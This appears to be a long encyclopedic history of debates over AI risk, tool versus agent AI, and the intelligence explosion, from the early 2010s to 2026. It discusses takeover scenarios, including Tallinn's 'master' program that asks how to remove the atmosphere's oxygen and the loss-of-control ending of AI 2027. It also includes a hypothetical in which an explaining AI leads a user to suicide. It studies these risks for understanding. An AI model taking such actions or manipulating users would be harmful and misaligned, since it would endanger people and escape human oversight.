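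The answers varied widely. Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave 2018, 2028 and 2050, while Nilsson gave 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hayes would not give a date because he did not think "human-level intelligence" was a meaningful idea. Legg said the chance of extinction soon after such a machine appears was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. AI Impacts later found median dates of 2025, 2035 and 2070 among those who gave all three.

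These medians are weak evidence of what the profession thought. Kruel chose whom to write to, and those who replied may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't. Several, including Pei Wang, J. Storrs Hall and Kristinn Thórisson, worked on general intelligence themselves, which most AI researchers did not. The wording of the questions also changed during the series. Even in a random sample of 28, a 50% result on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The interviews do show that respected researchers disagreed, and that the institute could not claim they had all failed to think about the question.

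LessWrong's members disagreed about how good the questions were. One version of the wiki page called the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out", and an editor accused Kruel of taking no care to avoid questions that would make researchers disdain the subject. Someone replied in another edit that people had been able to suggest improvements before he started and at any time afterwards. Survey researchers usually test their wording on a few people first.

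### Karnofsky's exchange with Tallinn

In a June post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2011 he discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, who supported it. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited a transcript of their phone call and the emails that followed.

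Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared the situation to defusing a bomb and thought even badly timed work was better than none. Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted the comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky thought the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

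Karnofsky then raised the idea that became central to his criticism. Once people knew how to make a computer do arithmetic, it far surpassed them practically overnight without rewriting its own code. If they came to understand prediction equally well, he suggested, they could program a computer to forecast the results of different actions and simply report them. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he had not considered, and the next day he sent back three possibilities:

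- The system can't foresee the effects of changes to its own code. It is then no more powerful than its makers, and there is no takeoff.
- It can foresee them and makes the changes, which is the familiar hard takeoff.
- It could improve itself but doesn't. Tallinn considered this unstable, because somebody could connect a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best action and carries it out. His example was a program that asks what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

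Karnofsky agreed that a system of this kind would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to take over the world. He and Tallinn disagreed about which kind of system people would manage to build first. Tallinn thought it easier to let early versions develop later ones. Karnofsky replied that a program needs a way to tell whether a change to its code is an improvement, and that learning this by trial and error would require a perfect simulation of the real world. He added that superhuman chess programs had come mostly from people finding the right algorithm. The chess example no longer supports his argument, since DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in 2017 from little more than the rules. But a computer can simulate chess perfectly, so AlphaZero met his condition for learning by trial and error.

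### A Friendly goal that goes wrong

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) presented three objections to the institute's case and a longer list of doubts about the institute itself in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments. He showed Muehlhauser a draft first and promised to read up to 50,000 words of officially approved replies, but warned that he might not read all the comments. The post was so long that one reader, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, proposed a separate discussion for each objection.

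Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built a superhuman AI with a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is, and had a formal argument that this function was Friendly. He also supposed that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He thought the programmers might translate their values into the formula wrongly, or the values themselves might lead to catastrophe even if translated correctly. Even if the formula was fine, the AI might misunderstand the world in a way that showed only after it had changed its surroundings.

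Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, who pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still published security proofs that turned out to be mistaken or to define security wrongly. Karnofsky's objection was based on the intuition that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance what all those intelligent people would miss. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and that the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He wrote that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years for the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. That concedes much of Karnofsky's objection, which was to a plan in which a wrong guess would be fatal. But Yudkowsky was right that nothing in the post led to a figure of 90%, and Karnofsky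 had admitted that he had no tight argument for it.

Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but replied that work that reduces the danger only slightly is still worth doing if nothing safer is available. The objection therefore depended on whether Karnofsky had a safer alternative.

### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky proposed tool AI as an alternative. He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, whereas a tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and other high-scoring options.

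Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one. If you don't like the route, you change the settings, and the program has no goal that tricking you would serve. This differs from the "Oracle AI" that the institute had discussed, which has goals of its own and answers questions from inside a box. Karnofsky thought that practically all software worked as a tool or could easily be made to, so he expected AGI to work this way by default. People could then read the AGI's reasoning and use the AGI to test a utility function before putting that function into any agent. He argued that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by assuming that AGI would be an agent.

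He answered several counterarguments he had already heard. Some people claimed that self-improvement must produce an agent, and he answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and stop. Some feared that a tool would do dangerous things to collect data, and he replied that it could treat its data as fixed and suggest collecting more. Others said that someone would build an agent anyway to beat competitors. He did not rule this out, but doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to use a theory of Friendliness. He thought the world would then need security measures to stop such people.

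Yudkowsky replied that a tool sounds safe when described in English but much less safe once someone tries to specify it. He identified four components that nobody knew how to build: one each to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain the result. Planning alone could require original research. People needed decades of mathematics and programming to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most twenty moves, and a machine that outdid them would have to invent its own methods.

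Explaining a machine's recommendation was just as hard. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of moves. Designers might therefore score a report by whether the user understands it and its prediction comes true. A reader called Viliam_Bur had shown how this might go wrong. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports that the user will certainly die of it soon. The user then dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

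The example is a sound objection to a machine that chooses its words for their effect on the reader, because such a machine is already acting on the world. Karnofsky had instead proposed a machine that only prints scores. But an important plan has far too many consequences to print, so the machine would need a rule for choosing which ones to show, and Karnofsky had not specified one.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments, using the example of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky sketched a version that would work as a tool. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's models of the world predict only the next 0 or 1 from its sensors, and that the programmers don't know what the parts of those models represent, so they couldn't build a display that explains them. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't work like a human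 mind either, yet people understand its maps. Yudkowsky countered with the 107 combined algorithms that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Karnofsky guessed that their makers had good ways of seeing why they recommended a film. Today's large neural networks are closer to Yudkowsky's example than to Google Maps, because researchers can explain only part of how the networks reach an answer.

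Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software is normally a tool, pointing out that cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, without asking anyone. A system administrator wrote on LessWrong that he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression". These examples give a reason to doubt that people would leave a useful tool as it is rather than turn it into an agent, though they don't show that agents are as safe as tools.

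Yudkowsky conceded more in the comments than in his main reply. When a reader suggested that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, he disagreed, and said he did not completely deny that the two differ in safety. He also accepted that a superhuman machine without self-improvement was possible but unlikely, and that it would remove one part of the work. Before the post appeared, Muehlhauser had told Karnofsky that the institute had not addressed tool AI clearly in writing.

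Yudkowsky denied that this was negligence, noting that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen tool AI as the obvious answer and that other critics each favoured a different one. He argued that the world needed specialists who could compare tools, agents and other proposals, and that the institute existed to employ them. This is a reasonable argument for having specialists, but it does not show that the institute's staff were the right ones.

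One reader compared the exchange to a political debate and felt his opinion shift with each sensible-sounding point. Few readers could tell whether a mathematical objection to AIXI also applied to ordinary software.

### How many things have to be true?

Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario depended on a combination of many uncertain claims. Specialised AI, he thought, might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He added that intelligence and friendliness might prove hard to separate in practice, since programmers judged an assistant such as Apple's Siri by how much it helped people. He thought it over 90% likely that the institute's idea of "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would eventually seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

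*Illustration (neither side used these figures).* Suppose that the institute's work matters only if six things are true:

- People build AGI this century.
- It becomes powerful abruptly.
- It pursues a goal of its own.
- Nobody can stop it.
- Its goal is harmful unless someone has taken special care.
- A theory developed now fits the machine.

If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

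The claims may not be independent. A machine that becomes powerful abruptly is also harder to stop, so the truth of one claim can make another more likely. If the first claim has an 80% chance of being true, and each of the other five has a 95% chance given those before it, the chance that all six are true is about 62%. Dependence can also lower this figure, because the methods that bring AGI soonest may be the ones that a theory of explicit goals doesn't fit.

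The total probability also rises if several routes lead to the same outcome. With three independent routes at 26% each, the chance of at least one is about 60%. Real routes would share some steps, such as people building AGI. If all three share that step, it has an 80% chance, and the routes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is about 56%.

Muehlhauser made this kind of argument in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He denied that the case for working on AI risk depended on a hard takeoff, arguing that machines that anyone can copy and modify could come to dominate the economy without one. He also raised the possibility of a "computing overhang", in which powerful hardware is plentiful before anyone has the right software. Once someone found that software, the world could go from one AI to ten billion as fast as people can copy a program.

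These routes raise the chance that AI is dangerous more than they raise the chance that the institute's theory will help. The world with ten billion copies might need regulation or better computer security more than a theory of goals. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted experts who would study the whole problem and drop any line of work that stopped being relevant. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission raised the standard of evidence. Donors can check whether an organisation with one narrow task has done it, but when the mission is open-ended they must rely on the general quality of the organisation's people.

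He was less troubled by some other doubts, such as whether AGI was near or whether an Unfriendly AI would choose to attack people. He noted that humans are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of many of them, but have not managed it. He thought these questions had already been discussed a fair amount, and he would have found the institute's case strong if they had been his only doubts.

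### Was this the right organisation?

Karnofsky would have been wary of the institute even if he had fully accepted its mission. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation. He thought withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating. The table lists his main complaints and what came of them.

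| Complaint | Muehlhauser's answer | What the institute did |
|---|---|---|
| After years of writing, its arguments were still unclear | Often true | He wrote introductions and papers, and planned more |
| It had few impressive endorsements, and the investor Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil seemed to disagree with its main views | Largely true; it had not tried very hard to get them | He said that it was starting to try |
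| It avoided demanding tests, such as producing a successful commercial invention | Products would distract from the mission, and 30-year forecasts cannot give quick feedback | It had begun to publish a strategic plan and monthly updates |
| Staff and supporters thought themselves unusually rational without good evidence | They probably were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated it, himself included | It helped to launch a separate Center for Applied Rationality |
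| It spent more time on blogging and rationality training than on AI theory | It had lacked the money and people for a research team | It ran research workshops, including one in November 2012 |
| The theft showed poor hiring or poor controls | Karnofsky was right to be concerned | It consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly |

Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he did not accept them as evidence that their author was unusually rational. He wrote that enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player do not show that the writer can play. He wanted to see impressive achievements instead. Muehlhauser thought this misunderstood what cognitive scientists mean by rationality. Reasoning well does not guarantee success, so a lack of success is weak evidence against any one person, though it is stronger evidence against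 a group that offers to teach others how to reach their goals.

The institute made real changes, but most were under way before the post. Muehlhauser had joined the staff in September 2011, and Karnofsky already considered him and the new development director a step forward. Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong that he had learned to manage by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved the same problem, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Several of the improvements came from a *For Dummies* guide to running nonprofits.

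One LessWrong reader asked how far people should trust the institute in a dispute with mainstream AI researchers if it had overlooked basic books on management. Its leaders also disagreed in public. Yudkowsky claimed that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in previous years, and Muehlhauser replied with a list of recent changes that had cost very little. Yudkowsky then said that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the donations had kept it going until it found somebody who could.

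By the following year the institute was spending more time on research. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps by posting a first draft on Facebook.

### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

By 2016 Karnofsky was leading the Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell's work on a wider range of causes. That year, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called the subject an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy and announced that the organisation would make a larger "bet" on it than on any other focus area, though not necessarily by spending more money.

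In September, Karnofsky (2016) explained his change of view in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. Few people with relevant expertise had seemed worried about giving a powerful AI the right goals, and he had guessed that they had good reasons they didn't bother to explain. The difference between tools and agents had seemed to him to be one of those reasons. He gave up this view as he got to know AI researchers better and saw how people received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

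The institute had therefore been right to tell him that experts' silence was not a rebuttal. But he changed his mind mostly because of evidence about the experts, much of which did not exist in 2012, so his earlier caution may have been reasonable. Neither his doubts nor his later view proves whether a machine would destroy humanity.

Karnofsky's forecast about software was partly right. The first widely used language models mostly answered questions and left the user to act, much as he had expected. Companies then connected them to web browsers and other programs so they could carry out tasks themselves, as Tallinn and the system administrator had foreseen. Engineers trained these models on data without writing down a utility function for them, which supports Karnofsky's doubt that the institute's theory would fit the machines people built. Training them this way does not remove the problem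 of giving such machines the right goals.

He also kept his opinion of the danger separate from his opinion of the institute. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 and published strong reservations about its research along with the grant.

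## From forum posts to books, papers and laboratory reports, 2013–2026

The institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to the education company Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organization, took over the training in rationality. MIRI's researchers and their guests now met at workshops to work on problems such as how a program that reasons by formal proof could trust the successor it builds. By 2016 mathematics made up most of MIRI's research, and Open Philanthropy had reservations about this mathematical work.

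Between 2013 and 2026, ideas from the early web pages and LessWrong reached an Oxford University Press book, refereed journals and reports by the companies that build AI. Good could only assume that each improvement in AI would help enough with the next one to keep the process going. Economists can now partly measure whether it does. The most detailed estimate so far suggests that it does not yet, but the answer depends heavily on figures that the companies report about themselves.

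### How a forum proof became a paper

A result about the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how forum work could turn into research. In this game, which Miller had used in 2008 to describe an arms race, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Most game theorists conclude that rational players who meet only once will defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. LessWrong's members had long discussed decision theories that might avoid this conclusion. One member, Vladimir Slepnev, proved that two programs able to read each other's source code could cooperate, but left the proof in an unpublished draft. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues reproduced the proof with his permission and built a general theory around it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

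Economists had found one solution in the 1980s, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. But if somebody adds a comment to one copy's code, the two programs defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

The program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as those axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. This is hard to see without the theorem, because each one's choice depends on the other's, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

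1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so arithmetic can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. So a proof of P exists, and the two programs cooperate.

Muehlhauser had listed this theorem among the obstacles to an AI that rewrites itself, but here it makes cooperation possible.

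FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would do better to defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the program that always cooperates. The extra proof needs slightly stronger axioms, because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot rule out that FairBot will find a proof of a false statement.

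MIRI held a workshop on the subject in April 2013, LessWrong's readers commented on a preprint, and two of the authors wrote a program that checked the results. A workshop at AAAI-14, a large academic conference on AI, published a version in 2014, according to the reference list of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). The authors opened with decades of earlier work on the problem and explained what they were adding to it, as Muehlhauser had recommended in 2011.

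They also admitted that most of their programs would be far from efficient, and their proofs assumed programs that could search for an unlimited time. Andrew Critch then worked out a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published his result in 2019. Researchers still use FairBot, which appears with the proof from Löb's theorem in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

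A forum suits this kind of work because any reader with the training can check a proof without trusting its author. The result is less useful for the AI systems that companies later built, which consist of billions of numbers. An opponent cannot prove much about what such a system will do by reading those numbers. The result also does not address whether the returns on self-improvement diminish.

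### *Superintelligence* and its first readers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the web writers' ideas to a much larger public. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, used Yudkowsky's term "seed AI", discussed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as a way of choosing a machine's goals, and responded to the idea of tool AI. He also gave an academic defence of the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a point on which Yudkowsky had reversed himself after 1996. Readers who had found the blog posts hard to follow now had one continuous argument with definitions and references.

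In Bostrom's proposed formula for the speed of takeoff, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimisation power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. When the machine does all the work on itself, its intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and reaches infinity in a finite time if recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles. If recalcitrance instead rises as the machine improves, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the growth model used above for the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, these cases are *p* = 1, *p* = 2 and *p* below 1. How recalcitrance behaves remains an open question. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than one lasting anything from minutes to a few years.

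From September 2014, Katja Grace, who had helped to found AI Impacts, led a LessWrong reading group through Bostrom's book, one section a week. The week on takeoff speed produced some of the most useful criticism. Bostrom had suggested that a machine with human-level intelligence could quickly gain a great deal by reading the internet. A participant asked why it would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still less capable and learning to read. The same objection applied to hardware. If adding more was cheap and helpful, the developers would probably do so before the machine reached the human level.

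Somebody replied that a less intelligent machine might be unable to read at all, so the ability would arrive in one jump, but admitted that the jump would then need explaining. Another possibility was that a human-level machine could earn or steal money for more hardware. That would help nine men in a basement far more than a government project that already had plenty.

The participant who asked about reading was right about the method, since companies have trained language models on a large part of the public internet. But this training happened long before the models could do a researcher's job, so this source of sudden gains was largely used up before it could cause an intelligence explosion.

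Readers also asked for numbers. Bostrom had not estimated when one project would produce more useful improvements for itself than everyone else produces for it, which it must do to outgrow the world. One reader thought this made his case for a fast takeoff weak, but did not claim that the conclusion was false. These were good comments of the kind a referee would make, but they came after the book was published, and nobody had to answer them. The quality of the comments also varied, and one of the longest that week was about a film in which a robot draws and dances.

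### LessWrong declines and reopens

The reading group met on a site that was already losing its best-known writers. According to the LessWrong Wiki, activity peaked in 2011–2013 at more than 15,000 page views a day and reached its low point in 2016–2017. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to concentrate on research, the Center for Applied Rationality did most of its work offline, and members in the San Francisco Bay Area could meet in person. Prominent writers moved to their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a subject belonged on LessWrong.

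Much of this happened because LessWrong had succeeded in recruiting researchers, as it was meant to, but it also made the debate harder for outsiders to follow. On LessWrong a newcomer could find an argument, the objections to it and the author's answers on one page. Once the writers had scattered, much of the discussion took place in offices and private conversations.

Bloom (2019) recalls in *A brief history of LessWrong* that some people declared the site dead. A team led by Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017 and relaunched it later that year on new software. The new site had full-time developers instead of volunteers working in their spare time. Activity recovered and then held steady. Bloom was part of the relaunched project, so he was not a neutral judge of its success, but his account of the decline agrees with the wiki's.

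The same team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 for research on giving AI systems the right goals. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. LessWrong had never had such a check on who writes. Members can publish individual posts without anyone's approval, so the forum is not peer reviewed.

### A philosopher examines the growth assumptions

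David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made the most sustained academic case against the intelligence explosion, which he called the singularity hypothesis. According to *Summary*, Harris's short guide to Thorstad's paper, the hypothesis is that each round of self-improvement leaves a system better equipped for the next, until it is far more intelligent than people. Thorstad argued against the step from "better equipped" to "far more intelligent", the weakest part of Good's argument.

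Web writers had already encountered several of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. Researchers in most fields need more and more effort for each new discovery, because they make the easy ones first. A part of a process that can't be sped up limits the whole, however fast the other parts become. Hardware also runs into physical limits. Large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in what computers can do, as with the chess ratings discussed earlier. He argued that such rapid and sustained growth is unusual enough to need strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had provided it. This argument did not require him to show that an explosion is impossible.

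Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the institute's working paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), but "undersupported" in the version that *Philosophical Studies* accepted in March 2024 (Thorstad 2024). The journal published the paper online eighteen months after the working paper appeared. "Undersupported" is easier to defend, because an assumption can lack support and still be true, and the burden of proof falls on whoever relies on it. Outsiders can't tell whether a referee asked for the change or Thorstad thought of it himself.

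An adequate answer to Thorstad has to provide the missing support. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, attempted this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI able to do researchers' work could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They presented a direct argument for this and a separate one about self-improvement.

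The direct argument compares growth rates. The number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year the systems became ten times as efficient to run and the available hardware grew 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought likely within two decades, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than before.

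They accepted that discoveries get harder and that researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade. They raised this to 10,000-fold to be cautious about laboratory experiments that can't be hurried. Their conservative forecast was a ten-million-fold rise, assuming no growth in the largest training runs and no self-improvement. If the forecast is roughly right, ordinary diminishing returns are not enough to rule out a century of progress in a decade.

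MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument relies heavily on treating overall progress as an average across fields, so that rapid advances in mathematics and computing could make up for slow ones in medicine. That works if the fields are separate, but where one technology needs several things at once, the slowest can hold up the rest. Suppose a job costs $100, half for calculation and half for laboratory work. If AI makes the calculation a thousand times cheaper, the job still costs just over $50, so the gain is less than twofold.

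*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is much less confident about self-improvement. It describes a case in which the first generation of digital researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, so progress would speed up briefly and then slow down. To avoid this, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance. The paper cites estimates that it generally does, and puts the chance of an accelerating feedback loop in software at about even. Those estimates are the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for, though an even chance leaves the matter open.

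### A scenario with dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* on their own website. Alexander had run LessWrong's early reader surveys. *AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own research and soon has machines far beyond the human level. In one ending humanity loses control, and in the other people slow down in time. The story format makes an abstract argument easy to picture, but it also invites the conjunction fallacy, which LessWrong had taught its readers to watch for.

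The authors published their forecasting models with the story, so readers could examine the assumptions. In one version, the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles repeatedly, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, all the doublings together take 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, at which point the length becomes infinite. Yudkowsky's sum of 1996 works in the same way, but with each step taking half as long as the last. In June 2025, two months after publication, a critic who writes as titotal examined the models on LessWrong, much as a referee might have done before publication, and objected that the results depended mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on the data. The authors published a reply.

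### What Anthropic reports about itself

By 2026, companies that use AI to develop AI had become a new source of evidence. The fullest account is *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published on its website on 4 June. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, but says this has not happened and is not inevitable. All the figures below are self-reported.

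| Anthropic's figure | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | A share of the code is not a share of the progress |
| The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that the Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive as no AI | People were judging themselves, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower |
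| On a fixed task, Mythos Preview made training code run about 52 times as fast in April 2026; Claude Opus 4 had managed 3 times in May 2025 | Staff set the goal and the measure of success |
| Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher in 64% of 129 cases, against 51% for an earlier model | Staff picked cases where the researcher had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude was the judge |
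| On a problem in AI safety, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, and two researchers closed 23% in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models |

The coding task is the strongest item because Anthropic gives it to every new model and can compare the results. For comparison, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. But the task has a clear goal and quick feedback, the conditions under which AI does best. Anthropic itself says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals.

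Anthropic replies that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right for recent years, but the work people still do limits how much the whole process can speed up. If choosing directions takes 5% of the time and gets no faster, the process could become at most twenty times as fast, even if everything else were instant. That would still be a dramatic change, so the rest of the work matters despite the weakness in Claude's judgement.

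The report also compares the length of tasks that Claude models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to twelve hours a year after that. This is fast, but it is not by itself evidence of a feedback loop, since companies were also spending far more on hardware and staff. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes such a loop from progress that speeds up because more people and machines are working on it, even while each improvement takes more work. It calls self-improvement recursive only if each system helps to build a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and if such gains continue from one system to the next.

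### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and perhaps with inventing it. They found people using the term in so many ways that they defined a narrower concept, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and hardware.

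Whether that happens depends on the strength of a feedback loop. Better AI adds to research effort, research makes the algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The product of the strengths of these three links has to exceed 1.

- **From research to efficiency.** Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, so the result is about 1.
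- **From efficiency to ability.** They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. From the effect of computing power on the index they estimate this link at 6.5.
- **From ability to research.** They had almost no direct evidence on how much research effort one more point on the index adds.

The loop therefore sustains itself if the missing number is greater than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15%. To check this, they used the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives a loop strength of nearly 0.6, well short of the 1 needed. On this account, AI is helping to improve AI, but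 the acceleration would fade without more people and hardware.

This is the calculation that Yudkowsky wanted in 2013, and it is a large advance on arguments from hominid skulls, but Cunningham and colleagues make clear that it is fragile. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that the efficiency of AI algorithms grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the first link is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the fourfold gain would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the figure has been rising.

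Their model also includes ways a real acceleration could stop. AI might improve one part of the training process until most of the cost comes from another part that it can't improve. An algorithm already at half its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Experiments need hardware, and by one estimate they took 90% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms without getting much better at everything else. Muehlhauser's definition of intelligence required skill across many domains, so it excluded an explosion of that kind.

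Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for ability that reaches infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds this harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each cycle of improvement takes must shrink rapidly towards zero. If building each new model takes at least a month, only twelve models can follow one another in a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and Ord's result doesn't show that such growth would be safe. For example, a quantity that grows as e^(*t*²) has a percentage growth rate that keeps rising but is finite at every moment.

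### A warning from inside the companies

On 28 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, published a paper on the intelligence explosion. Their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper had 22 authors and came out through a programme on AI science and policy at Cambridge University, according to 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, on a Korean news site. Those from companies signed in a personal capacity, according to *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), on the Greek technology site InfoCom.

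Here an intelligence explosion means that years of progress in AI take months or less. This does not require infinite ability, and steady exponential growth with a short enough doubling time would qualify. The reasoning resembles Shulman's side of the 2008 debate. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that only thousands of people do research on the most advanced AI, while AI systems can be copied and run in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Those systems would help build better ones, and the effective workforce would grow again.

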